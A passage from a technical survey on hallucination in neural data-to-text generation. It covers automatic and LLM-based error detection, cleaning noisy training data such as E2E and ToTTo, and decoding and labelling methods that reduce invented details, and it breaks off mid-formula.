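The best automatic entry came from Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University. A rule-based program first writes true sentences from the game data. For each sentence in the report, the entry selects the true sentences most similar to it, and a trained language model marks any words that conflict with them. Like the entailment test, it compares the report with sentences made from the data, but it can also show where an error is. It found 69% of the errors, and 76% of its marks were correct.

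In Laval University's entry, a program highlighted suspicious passages, and one annotator then used the highlights to check the report. This method found 84% of the errors, and 88% of its marks were correct. It was much quicker than the full protocol. Without the annotator, the program found only 50% of the errors, and two thirds of its marks were wrong.

The table shows the share of each type of error that was found. The figures for relation generation come from the earlier set of 21 reports, so they are only roughly comparable.

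| Type of error | Relation generation | Best automatic entry | Laval's program with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 34% | 78% | 86% |
| Wrong name | 39% | 75% | 92% |
| Wrong word | 0% | 51% | 68% |
| Context error | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Not checkable | 0% | 0% | 24% |

The automatic entries together missed 84 of the 622 errors in the test reports. Only 27 of these were simple mistakes, such as crediting a player with someone else's statistics. Another 26 involved comparisons, such as the Nets "out-scoring the Kings 28-28". Fourteen contained phrases like "the only other Net to reach double figures", which a program can verify only by checking the whole team and everything the report has already said. Thomson and Reiter expect such errors to make up a larger share as generators make fewer simple mistakes.

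### Large language models as judges

The 2021 entries needed training examples and rules for basketball, whereas a large language model (LLM) can follow instructions in plain English. The simplest LLM judge gives a text a single score. In span annotation, which is more informative, the model marks the faulty phrases, as Thomson and Reiter's annotators did.

*LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compares six models with crowd workers on 1,200 generated weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports. The prompt contains the data, the generated text, a list of error categories and the guidelines written for the human annotators. The categories include "contradictory" for statements that conflict with the data and "not checkable" for statements the data cannot confirm. For each error, the model returns a short reason, the exact phrase and a category number.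 A program then searches the text for that phrase. For TGen's output, a correct answer would quote "with a low price range", explain that the data give no price, and choose "not checkable".

Locating the faulty phrase is difficult because a language model has no built-in way to point at part of a text. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) compares three solutions. The model can copy out the whole text with tags around the errors, give the numerical position of each error, or quote the faulty phrase. Tagging was the most robust across four tasks. Quoting was competitive and used fewer tokens, but it fails if the quotation does not match the text. Semin and colleagues solve this with a decoding method that lets the model quote only phrases that occur in the text.

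Kasner and colleagues measured agreement as the overlap between marked characters, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 0.33 against the crowd workers when the categories also had to match and 0.46 when categories were ignored. Llama 3.3 scored 0.18 and 0.38. People did not agree closely either. When seven of the researchers annotated the same 12 texts, their average agreement was 0.44. The strongest models mostly agreed with the crowd workers at least as closely as two crowd workers agreed with each other.

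Low agreement doesn't show who is right, so the researchers also checked a sample of the marks by hand:

| Source of the marks | Marks checked | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models that reason before answering | 54 | 33 | 2 |
| Three other models | 54 | 19 | 24 |
| Crowd workers who had passed a test | 108 | 49 | 31 |

The remaining marks were partly correct, in the wrong category or impossible to decide. The reasoning models did clearly better than the crowd workers on this sample. However, the models' part of the sample contained equal numbers of marks from each category, including vague categories such as "incoherent", so the figures are not error rates for invented details.

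The models' mistakes included marking rounded values as misleading and treating subjective phrases such as "long-lasting usage" as factual errors. One model reported that the data had no wind speeds when they did, and another marked a passage as an error while explaining that the passage agreed with the data. Detailed guidelines helped, but adding five worked examples improved one model and made another worse.

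Later studies differ on how much the judges miss. *LEMON* (2026) used an LLM judge to mark unsupported passages in summaries, answers to questions and data-to-text outputs. In a small manual check, the judge mostly erred by marking too much, especially in the answers and data-to-text outputs, and clear misses were rare. Priyanka and colleagues, by contrast, found that their judges missed nearly all the plausible additions to WebNLG texts. The word "clear" may explain part of the difference, because failing to mark a plausible addition would seldom count as a clear miss. The judges and instructions also differed.

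The texts in *LEMON* came from the *RAGTruth* collection (2024) or followed its design. Two graduates annotated each output in *RAGTruth*. They, too, found it easier to agree on whether a text contained an error (91.8% of outputs) than on where it was (78.8% of passages).

The result can also depend on which model judges the text, as it did in Kochelka and colleagues' experiment with altered triples. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) averaged the error rates from two judges, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Averaging makes a study less dependent on one model but does not remove errors that both judges make.

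Span annotation is also poorly suited to finding omissions, because a judge cannot mark a phrase that is not there. A system could get a perfect score by saying very little, so Song and colleagues separately measured how much of the data each text covered.

### Choosing a method

Human annotation costs far more than using a language model. Kasner and colleagues paid crowd workers about $500 to annotate 1,000 texts, compared with $3.60 for o3-mini and $10.50 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At Thomson and Reiter's rate, annotating 1,000 basketball reports would cost about $30,000, though these reports are more than twice as long and each has three annotators.

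| Method | Finds | Often misses or misjudges | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-matching script | errors in the attributes it covers | details outside those attributes | patterns for each dataset |
| Entailment test | additions and omissions in short texts | loose paraphrases; cannot locate an addition | a template for each type of fact |
| Question-based score | additions and omissions that its questions cover | texts unlike its training data | training on the type of data |
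| LLM judge marking phrases | additions and wrong values, with reasons | omissions; some harmless wording marked as errors | under 2 cents per text in 2025 |
| One tested crowd worker | the same types of error | many real errors; some false alarms | about 50 cents per text |
| Three screened annotators | nearly all types, including context errors | omissions; claims that take too long to check | about $30 per long report |

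For short descriptions like the one of Cotto, the entailment test is a sensible default because it takes little compute and checks for both additions and omissions. For longer texts, an LLM judge is more useful because it shows where the errors are. Laval's result suggests having a person check the passages the judge marks. Kasner and colleagues also recommend comparing a judge's marks with expert annotations on a sample before relying on them.

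Plausible inferences remain difficult for every method. Onderková and Dušek, in *Checking for Implicit Assumptions in Data-to-text Generation*, consider both trained measures and LLM judges unreliable on them. People also have trouble, partly because they may apply different standards. Suppose the data say that the Memphis Grizzlies played at home, and the report says that the game was in Memphis. An annotator who checks the report against the input will find that the city was added. Thomson and Reiter check against the truth, so they count the city as an error only if the game was played somewhere else, which is rare. They argue that this standard is closer to what readers want, and easier to apply for annotators who know the sport. But under it, a system that invents a team's next opponent makes no error if the guess happens to be correct.

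Expert knowledge can also change whether an added detail is judged acceptable. González-Corbelle, Alonso-Moral and colleagues (2022), in *Dealing with hallucination and omission in neural Natural Language Generation*, trained a system to write Spanish weather reports for Galicia. One report mentioned hail when the table listed only showers and sunny intervals. The table could have listed hail but didn't, so the mention was clearly an addition to the input. A meteorologist nevertheless rated it acceptable, because widespread rain can bring occasional hail in some places.

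In the study by González-Corbelle and colleagues, a program first marked details in the reports that were not in the data, and the meteorologist then rated how serious each one was. A developer can use the program's marks to measure how often the system invents details, and the meteorologist's ratings to decide whether a particular report is fit to publish.

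## Do faulty training texts teach a model to invent, and does cleaning them help?

A neural generator learns what to write from human texts. If those texts mention prices, dishes or bands that are missing from their inputs, the generator may learn to add such details too. To test this, researchers have measured how faulty the texts are, corrected them, and trained the same models again.

### How reference texts come to differ from their data

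The E2E organisers asked crowd workers to express every attribute in the input, but did not penalise anyone who skipped one. Workers earned two cents a text, so careful checking was hardly worth their time. The organisers did not offer more because earlier studies had found that higher pay does not improve such work and can attract cheats. Their website rejected unusual characters, very short texts and repeated submissions, but it did not compare the content with the input, so a text that invented a beef dish for £10.50 could pass. Some workers saw pictures instead of a written list, which probably added noise, because it is hard to draw the difference between a restaurant and a pub.

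When Dušek and colleagues compared 50 E2E texts with their inputs, 30 matched, 11 left something out and 9 added something. The sample is small, so the true share of texts with additions could be from about 10% to 30%. In the same check of two older restaurant datasets, all 50 texts from BAGEL and 47 of 50 from SFRest matched, but the texts in both datasets were shorter and less varied than those in E2E.

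In WikiBio, the mismatch comes from automatic pairing. *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (2021) reports that the dataset matches 728,321 infoboxes with the first sentences of their articles. Dhingra and colleagues found unsupported content in 62% of the sentences they checked, but this figure is approximate because their judges often disagreed about what a reader could reasonably infer (kappa was only 0.30). In the same study, crowd workers rated the best neural system above the Wikipedia sentences it had learned from.

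Basketball journalists also know far more than the table contains. Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding*, estimates that about 40% of the content in RotoWire summaries has no direct match in the table. In 30 summaries checked by hand, 44% of the unsupported material was about history, such as winning streaks and career highs, and 21% was about the schedule. The rest covered events during the game, totals for several players, and the writer's own inferences. A model trained on these summaries learns from many sentences about a team's next opponent, but the input never includes that opponent's name.

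### Why training reproduces the noise

Training makes the reference texts as probable as possible, including their unsupported details. A toy calculation with made-up numbers shows the effect. Suppose that 100 references describe similar coffee shops whose inputs give no price, and that 20 of them mention a low price anyway. Let q be the probability that the model mentions a price for such an input. If nothing in the inputs distinguishes the 20 cases from the other 80, the log-likelihood of the writers' choices is

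L(q) = 20 ln q + 80 ln(1 − q)

It is highest where its slope, 20/q − 80/(1 − q), equals zero, which gives q = 0.2.

| Probability of mentioning a price (q) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood L(q) | −∞ | −92.9 | −50.0 | −69.3 |

A model that never mentioned an unlisted price would get the worst possible score, because it would assign zero probability to 20 texts that people wrote. The best-fitting model mentions unlisted prices as often as the writers did.

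How often the price appears in the output then depends on how the system chooses its words. Sampling picks words at random according to their probabilities, so about one description in five would include the price. Beam search looks for the most probable complete text, so it can include the price every time or never, depending on how the probability is divided among different wordings. If all 80 faithful references use the same wording, that wording has a probability of 0.8 and the price never appears. But if the 80 are split evenly among five wordings and the 20 texts with a price all share one, each faithful wording has a probability of 0.16 and the one with the price has a probability of 0.2, so beam search chooses it every time.

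The same reasoning applies to omissions. Suppose 30 of 100 references leave out the customer rating, and the other 70 are split evenly among "low customer rating", "poorly rated" and "one star". Each phrase has a probability of about 0.23, so leaving the rating out, at 0.30, is the most probable single choice. Each extra phrase also lowers the probability of the whole text, because it multiplies it by more numbers below 1. This favours short texts unless the system corrects for length.

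Real inputs rarely repeat so neatly, and a network generalises from one input to another. For example, it can learn that a drummer's biography usually names a band and then invent a name.

### Cleaning the E2E data

In *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, Dušek and colleagues corrected the E2E training data and measured the effect. They changed the inputs and kept the human texts. A script searched each text for the values it expressed and wrote a new input to match. For example, one input placed Cotto by the riverside and gave a price, but the worker who wrote the text put it in the city centre and left out the price, so the script changed the location and removed the price. The new input may be false about Cotto, but a generator only has to learn to express whatever input it receives. A script can rewrite inputs, whereas correcting the texts would require new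 sentences.

The researchers also removed training examples that overlapped with the test set. This left 33,525 of the 42,061 training texts, but the number of distinct inputs rose from 4,862 to 8,362 because the cleaning often assigned different inputs to texts that had shared one. The cleaning was imperfect because the script misreads about a fifth of the human texts.

They then trained TGen on four versions of the data and tested it with and without its reranker, which picks the candidate text that best matches the input. The table shows errors as a percentage of the slots in the original test inputs, averaged over five training runs.

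| Training data | No reranker: added / missing / wrong | Total | With reranker: added / missing / wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.06 / 15.77 / 0.11 | 15.94 | 0.14 / 4.11 / 0.03 | 4.27 |
| Only additions corrected | 0.01 / 13.08 / 0.00 | 13.09 | 0.04 / 3.04 / 0.00 | 3.09 |
| Only omissions corrected | 0.14 / 2.26 / 0.22 | 2.61 | 0.06 / 0.44 / 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Both corrected | 0.20 / 0.56 / 0.21 | 0.97 | 0.10 / 0.02 / 0.00 | 0.12 |

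Cleaning the training texts cut the slot error rate from 15.94% to 0.97% without the reranker, and from 4.27% to 0.12% with it. Cleaning alone worked better than reranking alone. It also worked better than a reranker that used the evaluation script itself to choose among the candidates, which left an error rate of 1.80%.

Cleaning the training texts did not make the output noticeably worse. With the reranker, BLEU went from 66.4 to 66.2. In a manual check of 100 outputs from each version with the reranker, missing slots fell from 22 to 0 after full cleaning, and slightly awkward phrases fell from 14 to 5.

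Cleaning helped SC-LSTM, another neural generator, much less, lowering its error rate only from 31.5% to 29.4%. Dušek and colleagues suspect that SC-LSTM needs placeholders for more of the values than the E2E data allow, a problem that cleaner data cannot correct.

### Why did correcting omissions help so much more?

Without a reranker, correcting only the omissions in the training data cut the error rate from 15.94% to 2.61%, while correcting only the additions cut it to 13.09%. Nearly all the remaining errors in both cases were omissions. Additions outnumbered omissions only after full cleaning with the reranker, at 0.10% and 0.02%, or roughly four slots and one slot in the whole test set.

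Dušek and colleagues suggest that correcting omissions gave the model more complex examples to learn from. If an input has eight attributes and the text mentions five, the corrected input has only those five, so the model sees a wider range of inputs. But they argue that accuracy, more than variety, explains the overall improvement from cleaning, and they leave separating the two effects to future work.

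A simpler explanation is that the data had more omissions to correct. Nie, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Recipe towards Reducing Hallucination in Neural Surface Realisation*, had crowd workers check 100 pairs from the original E2E test data. In about 24% of pairs, the text left out a fact from the input, and in 4% it contradicted the input. None of the texts added a slot value. The toy calculation suggests a further reason, since beam search can make a model omit facts regularly even when only a minority of its training texts do.

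The original test inputs also leave little room for additions. Dušek and colleagues repeated the evaluation on a cleaned test set with more varied inputs, where the script found more of them. This table shows only the added slots, as a percentage of the input slots:

| Training data | No reranker | With reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Only omissions corrected | 0.43 | 0.37 |
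| Only additions corrected | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Both corrected | 0.17 | 0.07 |

Correcting the additions in the training data removed about nine tenths of the additions in the output, while correcting the omissions had little effect on additions in the output. So noisy additions seem to cause invented details, as many researchers claim, but in E2E they account for only a small part of the total error. Dušek and colleagues write that correcting omissions reduced both kinds of error, but for additions their figures support this only in some comparisons.

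The script checks only eight attributes, both when cleaning the data and when counting errors. The Tuscan beef would stay in the cleaned data, and if a model learned from such texts to add dishes, the script would not count them. The experiment therefore shows what happens to invented prices, ratings and venue types, but not to details such as dishes. The uncleaned corpus is still in use, and Vázquez and Torres trained a language model on it for their 2026 study.

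### A cleaner that learns from noisy data

The E2E script needs handwritten patterns for every attribute. Nie and colleagues replaced it with a neural network that reads a text and predicts the input. The difficulty is that this network has to learn from the same noisy pairs that it is supposed to correct. They deal with this in several rounds:

1. Train the reading network on the original pairs. For each attribute, it chooses the value that best fits the text, or "none".
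2. Let it predict a new input for every training text, and rank the texts by its confidence.
3. Keep the top 40%, and remove any slot whose probability is below the average for that attribute.
4. Continue training the network on these pairs, then return to step 2. After five rounds, use the network to write a new input for every text.

The method assumes that the noise is moderate. If most writers who see "riverside" mention the riverside, the network can learn the connection despite the few who write "city centre". Its most confident predictions should then be more reliable than the original data.

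By the count of a rule-based checker, the share of mismatched training pairs fell from 35.5% to 16.3%. A single pass without the repeated rounds reached only 25.1%. Nie and colleagues then trained a plain sequence-to-sequence model, with no reranker, on different versions of the data:

| System | Outputs with missing or conflicting slots |
|---|---|
| Plain model, original data | 69.4% |
| Plain model, data cleaned in one pass | 28.9% |
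| Plain model, data cleaned in repeated rounds | 2.1% |
| Plain model, data cleaned by handwritten rules | 1.7% |
| TGen, original data | 18.1% |
| Slug, with its own rule-based cleaning and reranking | 6.5% |

The learned cleaner did almost as well as handwritten rules, and a simple model with clean data beat the more elaborate systems. However, this measure ignores additions. When crowd workers checked 100 outputs, they found omissions in 51% of the plain model's texts before cleaning and 3% afterwards. Additions fell only from 4.0% to 2.7%, a difference of about one text. The paper mostly demonstrates a reduction in omissions, although its title refers to reducing hallucination.

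The cleaner may even have introduced some additions, because it sometimes missed a value that the text expressed and left it out of the new input. After cleaning, the text in about 5% of the checked pairs contained a fact missing from the input, compared with none before. By the logic of the toy calculation, such pairs teach a model to add facts. A cautious developer would set the cleaner to keep a slot whenever it is unclear whether the text expresses it, and accept a few more omissions.

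### Cutting unsupported sentences from chart summaries

Sometimes the unsupported material is of a kind the input has no place for. The summaries in one chart dataset often included background information, and *Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization* found that 20 of the 50 it examined contained something the chart did not support.

The study first tested whether such material causes inventions. It used Autochart, a dataset whose handcrafted summaries contain only what the charts show. The researchers used GPT-2, an older language model, to generate sentences unrelated to the data, and inserted them into the summaries at random. They then trained one copy of T5 on the original summaries and another on the altered ones, and checked 50 outputs from each. They found no invented content from the copy trained on the original summaries and 27 cases from the copy trained on the altered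 ones.

This is clearer evidence of cause and effect than the E2E experiment, because the researchers added the noise themselves and looked for any unsupported content. But the inserted sentences were cruder than anything a journalist would add, and they made 43 of the 50 outputs repetitive, so the effect may be a different size with natural noise.

The researchers cleaned the real summaries with an entailment model, which scored each sentence against the chart data, and deleted every sentence that scored below a threshold. The filter made mistakes in 31 of 100 summaries, but training on its output still cut the number of generated summaries with invented content from 18 of 50 to 4 in a manual check. In ratings by 25 people, the share of summaries with outside information fell from 38% to 17%, and the share with correct values rose from 56% to 76%.

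The earlier steps of the study suggest that contradictions have a different cause. An older system that received no chart title contradicted the chart in 22 of 50 summaries and added unsupported content in 13. The researchers then switched to T5, included the title, and placed each label next to its value. The contradictions disappeared, but 18 summaries had unsupported additions until the researchers cleaned the training texts. Since the model and the input format changed together, either could explain why the contradictions disappeared.

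The model trained on cleaned texts wrote less, and 28% of its summaries were a single sentence, because the filter deletes unsupported sentences from the training texts without replacing them. The raters found the summaries slightly less informative (3.6 out of 5, compared with 3.8), but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Datasets built to be faithful

Wang applied a similar idea to basketball reports. A program matches the numbers in each sentence with the table and keeps a run of sentences about one player or team if at least one number matches. Summaries in the resulting dataset, RotoWire-FG (for "fact grounding"), average 206 words instead of 334. Wang also added statistics to the table that could be calculated from others, such as the points scored by substitutes, so some facts could be kept instead of deleted.

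Three existing neural models reported statistics more accurately after training on trimmed versions of the original summaries. Their relation generation precision rose from 75% to 80%, from 87% to 91%, and from 92% to 93%. This measure cannot show whether they invented fewer fixtures. Wang suggests that unsupported numbers had made it harder for the models to learn when to copy a value from the table. In a hand check of 246 sentences from one model trained on RotoWire-FG, 3% were unsupported and 12% made a wrong claim. There is no matching count for a model trained on the uncleaned data.

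Trimming also shortened the output, which was the main reason BLEU against the untrimmed summaries fell by more than a third for all three models. One model's output became more monotonous, following a fixed pattern of giving the score and then declaring one team "the superior shooters".

ToTTo relied on people rather than a program to clean its texts. It started with sentences and tables from Wikipedia that shared numbers, cell contents or links. Annotators highlighted the cells that supported each sentence, deleted unsupported phrases, and replaced pronouns such as "she" with names, and other annotators then corrected the grammar. One original sentence about the sprinter Gabriele Becker began by mentioning a national under-23 title that was not in the table. The final version mentions only the 1995 World Championships, where Becker competed individually and in the relay.

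The annotators found no support for about 30% of the candidate sentences, and the dataset excludes these. In the rest, deletion shortened the average sentence from 26.6 to 15.9 tokens, and the later steps lengthened it to 17.4. The work took a lot of human effort, but it preserved some of the variety of natural writing and produced about 120,000 training examples.

Even so, models trained on clean references were not always faithful. In *ToTTo*, judges found 93.6% of the reference texts faithful, but only 76.2% and 73.6% of the outputs from the two best models. On tables unlike those in the training data, the models' figures fell to 74.2% and 66.6%. *ToTTo* presents this as strong evidence that models often produce unfaithful text even when their training texts are faithful.

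That conclusion needs a qualification, because the annotators checked each sentence against the whole table, while the best models received only the highlighted cells with their headings and the page and section titles. A sentence supported by the full table may therefore contain details missing from the model's input. For example, one reference gives the number of races in a motorcycling season, which the annotator could count from the rows. The model could not count them and wrote eight instead of six. In a sample of 100 sentences, 13% required a comparison across the table and 12% required background knowledge. *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems in ToTTo* (2024) also notes earlier work that found relevant cells without highlighting.

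The problem of the missing actress in *Kids in Love* also occurs here when the input lacks the page title. A reference states that Michael Pillarella plays Tommy in the film *Pizza Bagel*, and the actor's name comes from the page title. A model that received the title named Pillarella as the actor, while a version trained without titles wrote that "harris" played the part. Anyone cleaning the data therefore has to compare each text with exactly the input the model will receive.

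### Correct the input, cut the text or drop the pair?

Correcting the input preserves the most training text, because the model still learns from every sentence that people wrote. Ji and colleagues also note that structured data are easier to correct than text. The method suits restaurant descriptions, where most errors concern a few known attributes. However, it can lose information. Nie and colleagues' cleaner changed a price range of £20–25 to "moderate", which matches the worker's phrase "average prices", but the model no longer learns how to put that number into words.

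Cutting unsupported details from the training text works for those that no slot can hold, such as a dish or a team's next opponent, but it makes the output shorter. This is usually acceptable in applications where a false statement does more harm than a missing one. If the output should state every fact, developers also need to check that the filter has not removed supported sentences.

Dropping every faulty pair is the simplest option, but it can teach the model to leave out too much. Dhingra and colleagues found that the fully supported references in WikiBio tended to omit much of the infobox. A model trained only on those references would have fewer unsupported details to imitate, but would probably also learn to say little. Nie and colleagues doubt that their own cleaning method would work on data as noisy as WikiBio or RotoWire, and they expect cleaning such data to take heavy manual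 work or outside knowledge.

Some researchers keep the noisy examples and label each with its degree of noise, as Filippova (2020) does in *Controlled Hallucinations*. Others generate new training texts with large language models. Vázquez and Torres cite one such dialogue corpus that had fewer additions and omissions than human-written ones. This avoids relying on careless, low-paid human writers, but a developer still has to check the new texts against their inputs, because a model trained on them would also learn any habits of the language model that wrote them.

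## Why does a model follow habits of language over the data, and can training or decoding correct it?

Models trained on ToTTo's cleaned sentences still add unsupported details, so noisy training texts cannot be the only cause. Tian, Narayan and colleagues (2019) argue in *Sticking to the Facts* that the underlying problem is networks learning the wrong correlations. A network may produce a word because it follows naturally from the words before it, even when the input data doesn't support it. Researchers call this reliance on a language prior.

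### How earlier words can outweigh the data

Each token depends on the input x and on the words already written, here called w. Bayes' rule separates the two influences on the next token y:

P(y | x, w) ∝ P(y | w) × P(x | w, y)

P(y | w) is the language prior, the probability of y given the text so far but not the data. P(x | w, y) measures how well the data fit a text that continues with y. A network only approximates the whole expression, and it may give the data too little weight.

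Suppose a decoder has written "Cotto is a coffee shop with a" but the input has no price or rating.

| Continuation | Language prior | Relative fit with the data | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a price, such as "low price range" | 50% | 0.1 | 42% |
| a customer rating | 48% | 0.1 | 41% |
| "location near The Bakers" | 2% | 1 | 17% |

Here the data favour the location ten to one, but the decoder still has an 83% chance of inventing something. The problem began when the decoder wrote "with a", because after a full stop or the word "near" it could easily have stayed faithful to the data.

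Tian and colleagues show a real output that may have gone wrong in this way. The infobox for Frank Lino gives a birth date, a birthplace and a photo caption, "FBI surveillance photo". A standard neural model wrote that Lino "is an American criminal defense attorney". According to the reference text, Lino belonged to the Bonanno crime family and later became an informant. Tian and colleagues suspect that the model produced "defense attorney" mainly because it sounds fluent after "criminal".

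The caption suggests another possible cause, a learned correlation between attributes. "FBI" in the input may have made "criminal" more likely, just as food[French] could make a restaurant model mention wine. Here the network does use the data, but adds a detail they don't support. A single output cannot show which explanation is right. A proper test would be to remove the correlation from the training texts and check whether the invented detail disappears.

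### Unfamiliar inputs and uncertain predictions

A network may also fall back on habits when the input differs from anything in its training data. Xu, Titov and Lapata (2023), in *Compositional Generalization for Data-to-Text Generation*, tested this on WebNLG. They trained T5 on inputs with a few triples (at most two in one version) and tested it on inputs with up to seven. In a harder version, the training data had only one example of each combination of relations.

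T5 did not generalise well to the larger combinations. Xu and colleagues then split each unfamiliar input into groups of relations that had occurred together in training, and had T5 write one sentence per group. This raised the share of texts that passed Dušek and Kasner's entailment test by 31%. The result supports the idea that unfamiliar combinations cause errors, but the test counts omissions as well as additions, and smaller groups are easier to describe whether or not they are familiar. *SPOR* (2024) extends such tests to large language models.

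Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, looked for a sign of trouble in the model's own probabilities. They measured the uncertainty of each prediction by its entropy:

H = −Σ P(y | x, w) log P(y | x, w)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens are plausible. Xiao and Wang averaged the entropy over each sentence that a neural model wrote for ToTTo, then had people judge the 5% of sentences with the highest averages, the middle 5% and the lowest 5%.

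| Average uncertainty | Faithful | Fluent | BLEU (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 41.3% | 46.0% | 10.2 |
| Medium | 78.9% | 87.3% | 31.5 |
| Low | 99.0% | 100.0% | 72.8 |

A model can be uncertain about a word because several wordings are equally good, or because it has learned too little to choose. To separate these causes, Xiao and Wang trained several copies of a model. If every copy spreads its probability over the same words, several of them are probably acceptable. If each copy confidently chooses a different word, the training data probably did not determine which to use. In an experiment on image captions, disagreement between copies correlated more strongly with invented objects (0.27 to 0.36) than uncertainty within each copy did (0.13 to 0.30).

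These results fit the explanation that unfamiliar inputs cause invented details better than the explanation that strong language habits do. A decoder that always followed "with a" with "low price range" would have low entropy there, so an invented price range would look like a confident prediction. Such confident inventions were rare among the most certain ToTTo sentences, though these may have been the easiest to write. The most uncertain sentences were often not even fluent, so difficult tables could also have caused both the uncertainty and the errors.

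Xiao and Wang built the measure into beam search by ranking candidates on

log P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) − λu

where u is the accumulated uncertainty and λ sets the size of the penalty. The method reduced inventions at some cost in standard scores, and the trade was best when u counted only the disagreement between copies.

### Confident decoding

Tian and colleagues try to detect the moment when a decoder writes a content word without consulting the source. They give each token a confidence score:

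C = A + (1 − A) × P_B(y | w)

A runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how much the decoder draws on the source at that step. P_B comes from a separate language model that learns the routine parts of sentences, such as "born" and "is a". A word can therefore earn a high score either by drawing on the source or by being routine. Some made-up values for the text about Lino show the effect:

| Word | A | P_B | C |
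|---|---|---|---|
| "born" | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.93 |
| "Brooklyn" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| "criminal" | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.37 |

To calculate A, Tian and colleagues compare a, the vector that attention collects from the source, with h, the vector that represents the words so far:

A = 2‖a‖ / (‖a‖ + ‖h‖ + ‖a + h‖)

An ordinary decoder mixes source information into its hidden state, h, so the network was changed to keep the two separate. In the trained model, the attention score A was about 0.6 to 0.9 for words the source supported, and 0.2 to 0.5 for routine words and invented ones.

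The score affects both training and decoding. During training, the system keeps each word of a reference text with probability

C^ρ / (C^ρ + γ)

where ρ and γ are learned, so it comes to train mainly on words with high scores. During decoding, it multiplies each token's probability by C^κ. On WikiBio the learned value of κ was about 0.65, at which "criminal" would lose about 40% of its probability relative to "Brooklyn". An optional step replaces any word below a confidence threshold with a placeholder, and deletes the placeholders at the end.

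The table shows results on WikiBio, including human ratings of 500 outputs per system. The pointer-generator is a sequence-to-sequence model that can copy words from its input. In PARENT, unsupported words lower precision and omissions lower recall.

| System | Faithful | Fluent | PARENT precision / recall | BLEU (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure-aware model | 66.4% | 89.0% | 74.0 / 44.0 | 45.4 |
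| BERT-to-BERT | 75.0% | 97.6% | 77.6 / 43.4 | 45.6 |
| Pointer-generator | 79.6% | 93.6% | 77.6 / 42.1 | 41.1 |
| Pointer-generator with confident decoding | 86.8% | 94.6% | 79.5 / 40.6 | 38.1 |

Confident decoding made more of the pointer-generator's sentences faithful, but shortened its average sentence from 19.1 to 17.0 words. For Lino, one of the confident models ended the sentence after "is an American". This avoids stating a false profession, but the infobox does not list a nationality either. The raters also accepted anything that the reference text supported, so the faithfulness ratings do not measure agreement with the table alone.

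Most of the method's gain seems to come from training, even though it is named for decoding. PARENT precision fell from 79.5 to 78.3 when Tian and colleagues trained on complete reference texts, but hardly changed when they removed the decoding adjustment. They also confirmed that a confident model depends more on the source by blanking out the source at random steps, which changed its predictions more often than those of a comparable model.

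On WebNLG, the method did not worsen BLEU or similar scores, but the experiment did not measure faithfulness. The method might work less well on restaurants than on biographies. In restaurant texts, "price" follows "with a low" so often that P_B would be high, and the invented phrase could get a good confidence score.

### Labelling the noise in each training text

Filippova leaves the network and the training texts unchanged and labels each input with the estimated amount of unsupported material in its reference text. The five labels range from cleanest to noisiest, and at generation time the system always receives the cleanest one.

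The toy calculation with 100 coffee shops shows why this could work. If the 20 references that mention an unlisted price are labeled noisy and the other 80 are labeled clean, the best-fitting probability of mentioning a price is zero after a clean label, compared with 20% without labels.

Filippova tested two ways to estimate the noise. The simpler one takes the share of distinct words in the reference y that do not occur in the input x:

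noise = 1 − (words in both x and y) / (words in y)

This counts every paraphrase as noise. The alternative uses two networks of the same design, one that receives the input and one that receives only the text so far. If the network without the input gives a reference word a higher probability than the other network does, the input probably does not support that word. The noise score is the share of reference tokens where this happens and the network with the input also predicts a different word.

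Suppose an infobox lists a person's profession but not their nationality, and the reference calls them "a french writer". After "is a", the network with the input gives "writer" a high probability. The network without the input keeps some probability for every nationality, so it gives "french" a higher probability than the other network does. Comparing the two tests for a language prior directly, word by word, and does not count reasonable inferences as noise. For example, one reference calls Ozren Nedoklan a "yugoslav footballer and manager", although the table lists neither an occupation nor a nationality. Word overlap scores this text as very noisy, but the two networks give it a noise score of zero. Filippova notes that the names of clubs in the table imply the occupation.

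The human ratings below cover 200 WikiBio examples. "Mostly faithful" often meant a plausible inference, such as calling someone born in Paris French.

| System | Faithful | Faithful or mostly faithful | Table cells covered | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure-aware model | 41% | 55% | 4.7 | 89% |
| Plain sequence-to-sequence model | 51% | 67% | 4.5 | 90% |
| Same model, word-overlap labels | 76% | 82% | 4.3 | 93% |
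| Same model, two-network labels | 66% | 80% | 4.5 | 96% |
| Confident decoding | 68% | 92% | 4.1 | 95% |

Both kinds of label made the plain model much more faithful, and the two-network labels did so without reducing the number of facts covered. The automatic scores are less favourable. The two-network labels raised PARENT precision from 75.9 to 78.5 but lowered recall from 42.0 to 40.3. Training only on the cleanest fifth of the data scored lower than the two-network labels on both measures, with a precision of 76.3 and a recall of 37.7.

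The ratings also depend heavily on the judging standard. Tian and colleagues rated the pointer-generator version of the confident model 86.8% faithful. The confident model in Filippova's comparison has matching automatic scores, but Filippova's raters judged only 68% of its sentences faithful, or 92% counting those that were mostly faithful.

### Labelling individual words

A single label for a whole text is crude when only a few of its words lack support. In *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation*, Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues therefore label each word. A noun, adjective or number scores 1 if it appears in the table. Otherwise its score depends on c, how often it occurs with one of the table's entries across the dataset:

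score = ((c − m) / (M − m))²

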